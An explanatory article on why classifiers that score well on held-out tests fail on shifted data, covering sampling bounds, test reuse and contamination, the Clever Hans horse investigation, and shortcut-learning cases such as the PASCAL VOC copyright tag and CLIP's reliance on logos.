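# Why models with high test scores fail on data unlike their training data

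## What a held-out test measures

In machine learning, a held-out test set is a collection of labelled examples that developers keep out of training and use to estimate how well a model will do on new data. Most accuracy figures in the field come from such sets. These estimates are often good but sometimes badly wrong. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases of models that scored very well and then failed on X-ray scans from unfamiliar hospitals, or on pictures of cows standing somewhere other than grass. Basic probability theory explains why a test score can be trusted and when it can't.

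### Training and test sets

A classifier is a rule that takes an input and returns one of a fixed list of categories. The correct category for an input is its label, which usually comes from a person who has looked at the input. In handwritten digit recognition, for instance, the input is a small grey image and the label is a digit from 0 to 9. To train a neural network on this task, a developer starts with a rule that contains many adjustable numbers, runs it on a set of labelled images called the training set, and measures how wrong its answers are. A program then shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. This cycle repeats many times, using only the images in the training set.

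Error on the training set is a poor guide to performance on new data. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates this with K nearest neighbours, one of the simplest classifiers. It labels a new image by taking a majority vote of the labels of the K most similar training images. If K is 1 and the classifier is run on its own training images, each image is its own nearest neighbour, so the classifier scores 100% even if the labels are nonsense.

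The remedy is to set some examples aside for testing. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) dates what may be the first instance to around 1960, when Woody Bledsoe of Sandia Labs received punch cards from Bell Labs containing 1,800 scanned letters and digits by 50 writers. Bledsoe trained his system on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on characters from the other 10. It got about 60% of the test characters wrong.

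Today developers normally split the data at random. Seldin advises shuffling it first, because a file may be in alphabetical order or some other order that would make its two halves differ. Seldin makes an exception for product reviews sorted by date, where it can be better to train on the earlier reviews and check on the later ones. This gives some idea of how accuracy varies over time, which a random split would hide.

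When we use a random split, we assume that every example in the training and test sets is drawn from the same fixed probability distribution over labelled examples. We call this the training distribution, P. We also assume that the draws do not influence one another. Examples that meet both conditions are called independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).

The history of MNIST, for decades the standard benchmark for recognizing handwritten digits, shows how the choice of test data affects what a test measures. In the original data from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, two thousand Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and five hundred high-school students wrote the test digits. The creators of MNIST mixed the two groups' digits and split them again; the most common version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The new test set resembled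 the training data far more closely than the old one, but it no longer measured whether a classifier trained only on the employees' handwriting could read the students'.

### The sampling bound

The true accuracy of a fixed classifier under a distribution P is the probability that it classifies a random draw from P correctly. When P is the training distribution, this is the model's in-distribution accuracy. Nobody can observe this probability directly, so a tester estimates it from the share of correct answers on n test examples. Since each answer is either right or wrong, this is the same problem as estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses.

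An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far off the estimate can be. The probability that measured and true accuracy differ by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Set that equal to a small number δ, solve for t, and the result is a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is ln 40, or about 3.69. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.000184, whose square root is 0.0136, so the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. On the MNIST leaderboard of February 1999, a K-nearest-neighbours classifier had a test error of 5.0%, or a measured accuracy of 95%. If the conditions of the bound held, its true accuracy was between 93.6% and 96.4%, with 95% confidence.

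The bound is somewhat cautious. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) used an exact method for right-or-wrong outcomes and put the 95% margin for 10,000 examples at one point or less. The chapter *Generalization in Classification* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* calculates how many examples are needed to get within one point. A normal approximation gives 10,000, and Hoeffding's inequality gives roughly 15,000. The second figure guards against error in only one direction, and the two-sided version above needs about 18,400. With any of these methods, halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

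The bound holds for any distribution P and does not depend on the model's size, the number of categories or the training method. It requires only that nobody used the test set to choose the model and that the test examples were drawn independently. Independence is easy to violate without noticing. Bledsoe's test set held 360 characters, but they came from ten people, and characters in one person's hand resemble each other, so they carried less information than 360 independent draws would have.

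### Where the guarantee stops

Every term in the bound refers to P. Let Q be some other distribution, such as digits from a country where people write their ones and sevens differently. The distance between the test score and accuracy under Q then breaks into two parts:

accuracy under Q − measured accuracy = (accuracy under P − measured accuracy) + (accuracy under Q − accuracy under P)

The bound limits the first bracket to a margin that shrinks towards zero as n grows, but it doesn't limit the second, which doesn't depend on n. With ten million test images from P, the margin would fall to about 0.04 points, but accuracy under Q could still be almost anything. This is because the test score doesn't depend on the classifier's answers to inputs that P never produces, so reversing all of those answers would leave the measured accuracy unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book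 on the theory of deep learning, also separates the error of sampling from P, which classical theory covers, from the term added by the change from P to Q, which needs its own assumptions.

One sufficient assumption is that no event is more than five times as likely under Q as under P. A classifier that errs on 1% of draws from P can then err on at most 5% of draws from Q, because a classifier error is itself an event. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves a theorem using a similar ratio, restricted to events above a chosen probability. According to the paper, the theorem doesn't cover most of the cases people care about in practice. In those cases, Q may contain inputs that never occur under P, and then no finite ratio exists.

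A more direct solution is to test on Q. The inequality does not involve the training data, so n independent draws from Q would certify accuracy under Q just as well. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a paper on the limits of passively collected data, derives this and points out that nobody can guarantee that a test sample comes from the target distribution. Sometimes the target does not exist yet, as when a hospital buying a diagnostic model this year wants to know how it will do on next year's patients.

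### Four faults behind a misleading score

People now use "overfitting" loosely for almost any disappointment that follows a good result, but at least four different faults can be responsible. One way to tell them apart is to imagine drawing a fresh set of test examples from P after the model is finished.

A model overfits its training examples when it fits them more closely than it fits P. The one-neighbour classifier is the extreme case, because it correctly labels every image it has stored. New examples from P reveal overfitting, and so does an ordinary test set the first time it is used.

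A test set becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose between models. Suppose a developer tries every value of a model setting K, scores each version on the test set and keeps the best. Each score alone is an unbiased estimate, but the best score tends to be too high because part of its lead is luck. Richard Duda and Peter Hart described this in their 1973 textbook as "training on the testing data". Seldin advises judging a dataset by how people use it rather than by its name. Careful developers therefore split their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between models, and a test set for one final measurement.

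If all the candidates are fixed in advance, the cost of reuse is modest. For 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, the margin that covers every model at once is 2.3 points instead of 1.4. The real danger comes when each new model builds on the scores of earlier ones. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* contains a neat demonstration. Generate predictors that answer yes-or-no questions at random, keep those that beat 50% on the test set, and let the survivors vote. With 1,000 predictors and 10,000 questions, the vote will score about 57% on that test set. On a fresh sample from P it scores 50%, as it must, since it has learned nothing. (Image benchmarks have held up far better under reuse than this worst case would suggest.)

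Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* illustrates its effect with two students. Ellie memorises the answers to past exams, while Irene has a poor memory but picks up patterns well enough to score 90% on any exam. If the exam reuses old questions, Ellie beats Irene with 100%. New questions from the same syllabus would show which of them had understood it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that evaluators do not know what models saw in training, which makes contamination hard to rule out for models trained on huge crawls of the web.

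Some recent papers define contamination more broadly, so that drawing a fresh test sample does not rule it out. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) includes training data that merely comes from about the same distribution as the test, such as the other half of a random split. By that definition, the classical training and test split is always contaminated. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) has a category for benchmarks that never leaked but whose source documents are in the training data. A model could answer new questions written from those documents from memory just as easily, so its score would stay high. The broader definition makes sense for someone who wants a benchmark to represent a general ability, but that is already a question about performance beyond P.

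New samples from P cannot reveal whether a model will fail under distribution shift. The model may have learned P well, but its users then apply it to Q. Testing it on another million examples from P would produce the same high score as before. Geirhos and colleagues point out that when all the test data is i.i.d. with the training data, testers cannot distinguish the rule they intended the model to learn from a shortcut, a rule that works on that data but fails elsewhere. Testers need examples from outside P to tell the two apart.

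### The out-of-distribution gap

Out-of-distribution accuracy is a model's accuracy on examples from a distribution Q that differs from the training distribution P. The figure means little unless Q is named, because accuracy varies with Q. The out-of-distribution gap is in-distribution accuracy minus out-of-distribution accuracy. *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (2025) uses the same formula. A digit classifier with 95% accuracy on P and 80% on the foreign digits has a gap of 15 percentage points.

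An older term, the "generalisation gap", invites confusion here. In the usage of Dive into Deep Learning it is the difference between error on the training examples and error on the distribution behind them, so both halves of the comparison concern P. If the same classifier scored 96% on its training images, its generalisation gap would be one point. A developer who looked only at that number would have every reason to be pleased. (To add to the muddle, Recht and colleagues use the term for pure sampling error on a new test set.)

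Measuring the out-of-distribution gap takes two test sets, and each has its own sampling error. With 10,000 examples in each, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the measured gap at about three points with 95% confidence, so a gap of one or two points may be noise.

Choosing the right comparison is harder. Suppose the foreign digits are also badly smudged, so that even a classifier trained on them would reach only 85%. Then 10 of the 15 points lost are due to harder images, and only 5 are due to training on the wrong country's digits. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in real use, chooses the in-distribution comparison case by case because the ideal comparison set often does not exist, and the researchers had to construct the closest one they could from the available data.

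## The Clever Hans horse

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who appeared to do arithmetic but was really watching the person who asked the questions. Machine-learning researchers say a model shows the Clever Hans effect when it gives right answers because of an unintended cue that the test leaves in place. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reports the trials series by series in more than 250 pages. The investigators could ask the horse the same question twice and change only the cue, which the makers of image datasets can rarely do.

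Oskar Pfungst was a psychologist at the University of Berlin. Carl Stumpf, who directed its Psychological Institute, led the investigation and wrote the book's introduction and supplements.

### Pins, balls and carrots

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, believed that a horse could learn to think if somebody taught it the way schools teach children. He gave Hans lessons for about four years in the courtyard of an apartment house. Von Osten told Stumpf that in the first lesson he stood one wooden pin in front of the horse, said "Raise the foot! One!", and guided the foot by hand so that it tapped only once. Then he moved on to two pins, and to three, rewarding right answers with bread and carrots. To teach addition, he set up five pins and hid three behind a cloth. Hans tapped twice for the visible pins, von Osten lifted the cloth, Hans tapped three more times, and von Osten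 said "and three" with emphasis. Later he left out the pins and asked how much two and three made. For multiplication, he slid balls along a school counting frame in groups, so that two pairs with a gap between them stood for two times two.

By the summer of 1904, Hans could apparently add 2/5 and 1/2, tapping nine times for the numerator and then ten for the denominator. He also seemed to be able to give the factors of 28, spell words using a chart of numbered letters, and work out the date of the following Friday. Von Osten never charged admission to see him.

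Von Osten took correct answers to sums the horse had never practised as proof that Hans understood what numbers mean. Stumpf counted only 25 pairs of numbers with a total of ten or less, so a teacher could have drilled Hans on every one. Larger numbers have far too many combinations to drill, and von Osten said he had left Hans to work out the multiplication table for himself.

Testing Hans on new sums was in effect a held-out test. Two authors had argued in print that he just had an exceptional memory, and one of them called him a "four-legged computing machine". His success on new sums was strong evidence against rote memory, but he could still have been using a cue that accompanied new sums as reliably as old ones.

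Pfungst never saw the early lessons, so he had to reconstruct how Hans learned the cue. When von Osten asked for three taps, he bent forward to watch the hoof, and at the third tap he straightened up a little without knowing it. Hans sometimes stopped at this movement and sometimes carried on, but he got a carrot only when he stopped. The pins and balls changed from one trial to the next and the number words meant nothing to Hans, so the straightening was the only constant signal. As Hans improved, von Osten became less tense and his movements shrank, which gave Hans years of practice on gradually fainter signals.

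### The commission of September 1904

Many people suspected fraud. The best argument against it was that Hans also answered when von Osten was away. A zoologist and traveller called Schillings arrived in July as a sceptic, got right answers himself, and was soon bringing new guests every day. About forty people eventually got Hans to respond fairly readily. But most people who tried got no reaction, and until Pfungst made friends with the horse, only von Osten and Schillings could rely on Hans to answer.

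On 11 and 12 September, thirteen people, including Stumpf, the circus manager Paul Busch and the director of the Berlin zoo, spent about eight hours investigating. One member watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and others his hands, while Busch watched the man as a whole. Nobody saw a signal. They declared unanimously that no tricks were involved, and also ruled out "unintentional signs of the kind which are at present familiar".

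Many readers concluded that the commission believed the horse could think. Stumpf objected that its members had only set out to decide whether von Osten and Schillings were cheating, and had asked for a scientific investigation to follow. Still, the sentence about unintentional signs went too far, because the members had looked for a cue, failed to see one, and inferred that no cue of a known kind was there.

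Five trials came close to a better method. Schillings gave Hans a number and left. Von Osten, who had been waiting indoors and did not know the number, then asked Hans for a calculation with it. Hans usually tapped the number itself instead of the answer. Other people in the courtyard knew the number, and Pfungst tentatively suggests that Hans was responding to one of them.

### Taking away the answer

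From 13 October to 29 November, Stumpf, Pfungst and E. von Hornbostel, who kept the records, worked with Hans about four times a week, often inside a canvas tent. In trials "with knowledge" the questioner knew the answer, and in trials "without knowledge" nobody present did. The researchers alternated the two so that von Osten could not blame the failures on Hans being tired or sulky.

In one test, the questioner held up a card with a number on it, and Hans had to tap out the number. He was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner had seen the card, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody had. In one series with von Osten as questioner, Hans tapped 14 for an 8 that von Osten hadn't seen, then tapped 8 once von Osten had looked at the card. For a 10, he tapped 17 before von Osten looked and 10 afterward.

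To test Hans on addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 out of 31 sums right. The two men repeated each sum as soon as they both knew the answer, and Hans then got 29 out of 31 right.

Some of the exceptions also suggested that Hans relied on people who knew the answers. Pfungst asked him to spell three words while knowing the positions of only two letters on the chart, *a* and *s*, and Hans got only those letters right. In another series, Hans named the correct weekday for 4 of 14 dates. His keeper was standing by and knew the weekdays of those four dates. When the experimenters moved on to more distant dates, neither the keeper nor the horse could name the weekdays.

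Hans evidently needed something from the people around him, so the experimenters tested whether he needed to see them. They fitted him with blinders 15 centimetres square, and the questioner stood where Hans could hear but not see him. Hans strained so hard to see the questioner that in some trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded, and Pfungst put these trials in a separate category.

| Test | Cue present | Cue removed |
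|---|---|---|
| Number cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Whispered sums | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Large blinders | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

The third category, undecided trials, was useful in an earlier experiment. Von Osten had at first allowed only small blinders, and he had cut their straps because he thought they bothered the horse. They stuck out at a wide angle and blocked only the rear part of Hans's field of vision, so he could often peer over the edge. Of the 108 trials with them, 39 were undecided, and Hans was right in 72% of those. He was right in only 24% of the 25 trials in which he had apparently not seen the questioner. Von Osten counted the undecided trials as unseen, which raises the score for unseen trials to about 53% and makes it look as if Hans did not need his eyes. Schillings got 50% with the same small blinders. A test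 that only partly removes a cue tends to give a middling score like this, which believers can easily read as a sign of real ability.

### Producing the cue on purpose

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent his head and trunk slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the number von Osten expected, his head jerked slightly upwards, and Hans stopped. When Pfungst later studied the same jerk in volunteers, it seldom reached a millimetre.

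To check that the questioner's head jerk came before the horse's reaction, one observer timed the questioner with a stopwatch while another timed the horse. With Schillings and Pfungst as questioners, the head moved first in 74% to 100% of the trials, depending on the series. The results for von Osten were much less consistent. In Stumpf's first eight trials with him, the horse was recorded as reacting first in all eight. In later series von Osten mostly moved first, and Pfungst blamed the early results on observers who had not yet learned to spot such small movements. That is plausible, but a determined sceptic with only the timing evidence could still have doubted that the jerk came first.

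The decisive evidence came when Pfungst made the movements deliberately and repeatedly got wrong answers from Hans, though some popular accounts say he never managed to. Hans did nothing while Pfungst stood upright, whatever the question, and began to tap when he stooped, even if Pfungst had asked nothing and was only bending down to write a note. When Pfungst told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the twentieth tap, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but did not move until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. All 26 tests of this kind had the same result.

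The deliberate tests also explained several habits that visitors had taken for signs of thought. Hans tapped faster when the answer was a large number, as if he wanted to finish a tedious job. Pfungst found that the speed depended on how far forward the questioner leaned, and von Osten leaned further when he expected a long count. Sometimes Hans seemed about to add one tap too many and then stopped himself, which happened when the signal to stop came while his foot was already on its way down.

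Back in the laboratory, Pfungst played the part of the horse. He asked 25 people, including some young children, to stand beside him and concentrate on a number while he tapped with his hand until he thought he saw a signal to stop. All but two made the same kind of involuntary movement, and none of them worked out what he was looking for. Because nearly everybody signalled in this way, Hans's success with strangers did not prove, as it had seemed to, that nobody was signalling to him.

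Von Osten was not persuaded. When the blinders first made Hans fail, he flew into a rage at the horse, but by the next day he believed in Hans as firmly as ever. He explained away every failure, claiming for instance that a questioner who did not know the answer lost the horse's respect. After Stumpf told him the results, von Osten forbade further experiments, which cut some series of tests short. Pfungst would have liked to repeat several tests in which earlier investigators had got different results.

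### Where the comparison with machine learning holds

Hans's training distribution consisted of questions from a visible person who knew the answer, and his exhibitions drew on the same distribution. He gave von Osten the right answer about 90% of the time, but asking him more sums under the same conditions would not have revealed how he did it.

The trials without knowledge came from a different distribution, in which the questioner was still visible but did not know the answer. Hans's accuracy on number cards in these trials was 8%, an out-of-distribution gap of 90 percentage points. Unlike the gap for the smudged foreign digits, this gap did not come even partly from harder questions, because the two kinds of trial alternated and used the same kind of card.

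Changing the questioner was a less demanding test than it looked, because it changed the voice, face and clothes but kept the jerk of the head that Hans used as a cue. A shift in conditions exposes reliance on a cue only if it breaks the link between the cue and the answer. Testers who vary everything except the cue can record many impressive successes, as Schillings did.

Stumpf thought that if four years of patient teaching had produced no trace of conceptual thought, this supported the old view that animals like the horse are incapable of it. Pfungst wrote only that nobody had yet proved such thinking in animals. His caution was justified, because Hans could earn every carrot by watching von Osten and so had no reason to learn to count. The lessons could hardly show whether a horse would learn to count if that were the only way to get the carrot. Similarly, a classifier that relies on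 a spurious correlation may still have been capable of learning the core feature from different data.

### Where it breaks down

The cue in a photograph is part of the photograph. Grass often appears behind cows, but it does not rearrange itself to match whatever answer the tester has in mind. Hans took his cue from a living person who knew the answer and was waiting for it, so it was right for any question at all, as long as the questioner could express the answer as a number of taps. (A model trained on a grader's approval is a closer match in this respect than an image classifier is.)

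Harder questions would therefore not have made Hans fail. Stumpf regretted that von Osten had never asked for the cube root of 729, which is 9. Pfungst made the same point about the logarithm of 1000, which is 3, and about the value of Chinese coins. Von Osten never asked such things because he kept to his syllabus and would not start on the number 5 until Hans had mastered 4. If he had skipped ahead, he would have found, to his amazement, that no question was too difficult for the horse. A right answer to a question that Hans had no means of understanding would have been the warning sign.

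Something like this did happen with French. Hans was supposed to know only German, and he ignored questions in other languages. One day Schillings told him "Dis deux!" and Hans tapped twice. Schillings tried larger numbers, and Hans answered correctly up to *soixante* but failed at *soixante-six*, because Schillings had begun to doubt.

Impressive answers to hard questions made people more credulous. *The Elberfeld Horses* (Vezzani, 2013) describes how Karl Krall, a jeweller who inherited Hans in 1909, taught several other horses by von Osten's methods. Two of them, Muhamed and Zarif, worked out roots within seconds, which Hans had never done. The psychologist Édouard Claparède wrote that the horses really counted, though he later changed his mind. In 1913 a Danish conjurer, Faustinus, put a deliberate mistake in a fourth-root problem and noticed that the groom spotted it at once. Muhamed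 answered correctly only when he could perceive the groom, who stopped the tapping with a slight shake of his head. Once Faustinus knew the signal, he too could get right or wrong answers at will. Krall stopped the inquiry before it was finished, so the evidence is weaker than Pfungst's. The signals in this case seem to have been intentional.

The pattern of Hans's mistakes could also have given him away, even without tests using blinders. He was unreliable with the number 1, because a questioner who has just begun to concentrate finds it hard to relax after a single tap. Von Osten once asked how much to add to the numerator of 7/8 to get a whole number, and Hans repeatedly tapped too many times. Asked the same about 5/8, he tapped 3 straight away. Von Osten remarked that Hans always went wrong when the difference was 1, but he didn't pursue it. A pupil who can manage eighths but not the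 number 1 is probably not doing arithmetic.

Hans's scores also depended on the tester's skill, whereas a classifier normally gives the same answers whoever runs the test. In the first half of Pfungst's own trials, Hans got the number 1 right 49% of the time and the number 7 right 53% of the time. In the second half, the figures were 92% and 96%, an improvement Pfungst attributed to himself and not to the horse.

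Pfungst found records of seven cases in which Hans seemed to know better than the questioner, and these fit this explanation least well. In one, Pfungst asked for 16 less 9, wrongly expected 5, and got 7. He attributed this to poor concentration, which could delay the signal by a tap or two. That would explain several of the cases, but he proposed it after the fact. It does not easily explain why Hans tapped 16 when Count zu Castell expected the sum of 5, 8 and 3 to be 10, and Pfungst left that case unexplained because he had too little detail. Seven cases are very few compared with the hundreds of controlled trials, although Pfungst thought that nothing had won Hans more followers.

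### Blind testing

Researchers call a procedure blind when the people who could influence a result do not know what the result should be. In a double-blind experiment, neither the experimenter nor the subject knows which condition the subject is in. Vezzani credits Pfungst's discovery with changing how researchers run experiments in many fields where they deal directly with animals or people.

Even if the questioner doesn't know the answer, a horse can still take cues from somebody else in the room who does, as Hans's keeper did in the calendar tests. The writer Maurice Maeterlinck made a similar mistake at Elberfeld. He drew cards without looking at them, placed them in front of Krall's horses, and reported that they tapped the correct totals although he was alone with them. Faustinus later found that the groom could signal to Muhamed, one of the horses, from outside the stable and from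 a considerable distance.

Irene Pepperberg, who worked with the parrot Alex, and Allen and Beatrix Gardner, who worked with the chimpanzee Washoe, objected to removing people from tests altogether. They argued that some abilities appear only within a relationship with a familiar person, so an animal tested alone might fail to show an ability it has. A compromise is to keep the person but prevent them from giving cues. In 2004, Juliane Kaminski, Josep Call and Julia Fischer tested the vocabulary of a border collie called Rico by having his owner ask for objects that were in the next room, so that the owner could not influence Rico's choice.

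Researchers can also suspect a cue that the animal is not using. In a 2012 experiment by Schmidjell and colleagues, dogs chose between objects with their owners present. Without a pointing gesture from the experimenter, the dogs chose at chance level, so whatever the owners knew did not help them.

Some AI researchers now recommend the same discipline for testing machines. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* advises evaluators to design control experiments and to be sceptical of their own hypotheses as well as other people's. *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, recommended methods used to study babies and animals. Its abstract suggests that neglecting these methods may partly explain why AI systems beat people on many benchmarks but still struggle with real tasks that require the same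 abilities.

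## Shortcuts and spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a link between an input property and the label, such as grass and cows, that holds in the training data but not everywhere the model is meant to work. A shortcut relies on such a link, so it does well on in-distribution tests and fails where the link doesn't hold. A core feature is a property that developers want the model to use, such as the animal's shape.

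### Four sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from other decision rules using four sets of rules, each contained in the one before. They illustrate the sets with the task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons.

The largest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel, which fails because the moons are white too. The second set contains the rules that label the training images correctly, some by overfitting. The third contains the rules that also succeed on new images from the training distribution. The fourth contains the intended solution, which keeps working when the distribution changes. Shortcuts are the rules in the third set but not the fourth.

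Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network of three fully connected layers to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also bigger. A model could therefore get every answer right by using shape, position or the number of white pixels, and a test set with the same layout would not show which it had used. The network did well on new images of the same kind, but when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, so it had learned position. Varying the size of the shapes would not have revealed this, although it would have exposed a rule that counted pixels.

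Nothing in the training images indicated that shape was the property the researchers had in mind. The type of network also mattered, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, could not have taken this shortcut.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers seldom define the Clever Hans effect formally, and equates the effect with what the survey defines as a shortcut. Both terms describe the same failure, but "shortcut" refers to the rule a model uses and "Clever Hans effect" to the misleading success that rule produces.

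### Why the most accurate rule can be a shortcut

In the star-and-moon task, the intended rule and the shortcut score equally well on the ordinary test. In other tasks, the shortcut often scores higher because its cue is easier to detect than the core feature.

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and the two are equally common. Cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, so the background matches the label in 95% of images. A shape detector that ignores the background is right in 85%, because some animals are far away or half hidden. Both rates are the same for cows and camels. Suppose also that the two cues' errors are independent given the label, so the shape detector misclassifies cows on sand as often as cows on grass.

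| Rule | Held-out test | Random backgrounds | Reversed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by background | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Go by shape | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The background rule has an out-of-distribution gap of 45 points on random backgrounds and 90 points on reversed ones, while the shape rule has no gap on either. Yet the background rule scores ten points higher on the held-out test, far too large a difference to be sampling error with 10,000 images. That ranking is correct for the training distribution, where the background rule is more accurate.

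Perhaps a cleverer rule could combine the two cues. When they agree, there is nothing to decide. When they disagree, either the background is right and the shape detector wrong, which happens in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of all images, or the reverse, which happens in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(background is right | cues disagree) = 0.1425 / (0.1425 + 0.0425) ≈ 0.77

The most accurate rule therefore follows the background whenever background and shape conflict, which means that it ignores shape altogether. A training program that finds this shortcut is working correctly, because the developer asked for the highest accuracy on this distribution. More images from the same source would only make the background's advantage clearer. Geirhos and colleagues likewise observe that very large datasets still contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

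Unlike the one in the example, a real shape detector is surer of some images than of others. The shape of a cow in full view might favour "cow" by odds of 1,000 to 1, which would outweigh the 19 to 1 odds against it from a beach background, so the best rule would still call it a cow. A classifier can therefore rely heavily on backgrounds and still pass a spot check with a few clear pictures of cows on sand.

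The better rule depends on where developers will use the model. The background rule's accuracy equals the share of images there in which the background agrees with the label, so the shape rule is better only if that share is below 85%.

### The tag on the horse photographs

The best-known real case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 categories of object. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on it. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that uses statistics to summarise many small patches of an image. The other was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, and then adapted to PASCAL VOC.

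On horses, the two were almost level. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the images with horses above those without, was 80% for the Fisher vector classifier and 82% for the network. (Over all 20 categories the network led by 72% to 60%, so the tie was not typical.)

To find out what each classifier relied on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the classifier's score for "horse" and works backwards. It divides each unit's share of the score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed, until the whole score is spread over the pixels. The pixel scores can then be displayed as a heat map.

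The network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider, but for some images the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs in both the training and test sets had such a tag, and no one had noticed in the years that PASCAL VOC had served as a benchmark.

The researchers then cut the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These edits changed only the cue, as Pfungst did when he stooped deliberately, so they are stronger evidence than the heat maps that the classifier relied on the tag.

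Four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so the classifier must have had other ways of recognising them. Reading thousands of heat maps one by one is slow, so the team developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort them. The program shrinks all the maps for a category to one small size, links each map to those most like it, and looks for groups with few links between them. A sudden jump (called an eigengap) in a series of numbers computed from the links indicates the number of groups. A person then looks at a few examples from each group.

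SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse images. In one, the relevance fell on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two were due to the tag, one in portrait photographs and one in landscape photographs. SpRAy presumably separated these two because the tag was in a different place in each. This suggests that SpRAy would have more trouble with a cue that has no fixed position, such as the texture of fur.

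The network also used a shortcut, but this one came from the researchers' preparation of the data rather than from the photographers. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. Around aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. SpRAy identified a group of aeroplane images in which much of the relevance fell on the padding, a pattern the researchers had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by eye. When they filled the borders with random noise instead, the score for "aeroplane" dropped sharply.

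A person still has to judge whether each group SpRAy finds reflects a valid reason for the classification. A copyright tag is plainly the wrong reason to label an image "horse", but hurdles are more debatable because a picture with hurdles is more likely to contain a horse.

### Models trained without labels

The tag was useful to the Fisher vector classifier because it predicted a label. Many developers now start with a model trained on huge amounts of data without category labels, then train a small classifier on its output. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in these pretrained models.

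One of the models was CLIP, which learned to match images from the internet with the text that accompanied them. It turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and similar images should get similar lists. PubMedCLIP is CLIP trained further on medical images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues used it to build a COVID-19 detector for chest X-rays. They combined scans without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health with a smaller, more varied collection from the website GitHub, which included scans with and without the disease.

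The detector's accuracy on the test set was 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It got every scan from the National Institutes of Health right, but its accuracy on the GitHub scans was 75.2%. It wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the GitHub scans without it, a rough figure because the test set held only 25 such scans. An extension of the relevance method that explains why two images get similar representations pointed to the likely cause, which was that PubMedCLIP was matching scans by the writing on them.

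CLIP also relied on a shortcut. A classifier built on it distinguished eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, but the relevance maps showed that CLIP treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. When the researchers put the logo on every picture, accuracy fell to 80.5%. Two other models trained without labels, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, lost almost no accuracy in this test.

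Photographs of fish often include people, and relevance maps showed that all the models trained without labels focused on the people. The researchers then kept only the pictures with people in them and rebalanced the kinds of fish, so that the presence of a person no longer helped with classification. SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' from 83.1% to 75.6%, while a network trained with labels from the start lost two percentage points.

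Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. Writing and faces help to match a picture with its caption, so CLIP's training favoured them. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned by recognising that two random crops came from the same photograph, and a person in the middle tends to appear in both. These features were useful for the training tasks but became a liability when developers reused the models to identify fish. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, warns in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that a widely used base model can become a single point of failure for everything built on it.

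The study also covered anomaly detectors, which compare photographs of factory products with stored photographs of defect-free ones. A simple detector missed 4% of the defects. When the researchers switched to a better program for shrinking the photographs, which smooths out pixel-level noise, the detector missed 26%. The noise had raised every product's anomaly score, and without it many defective products fell below the alarm threshold.

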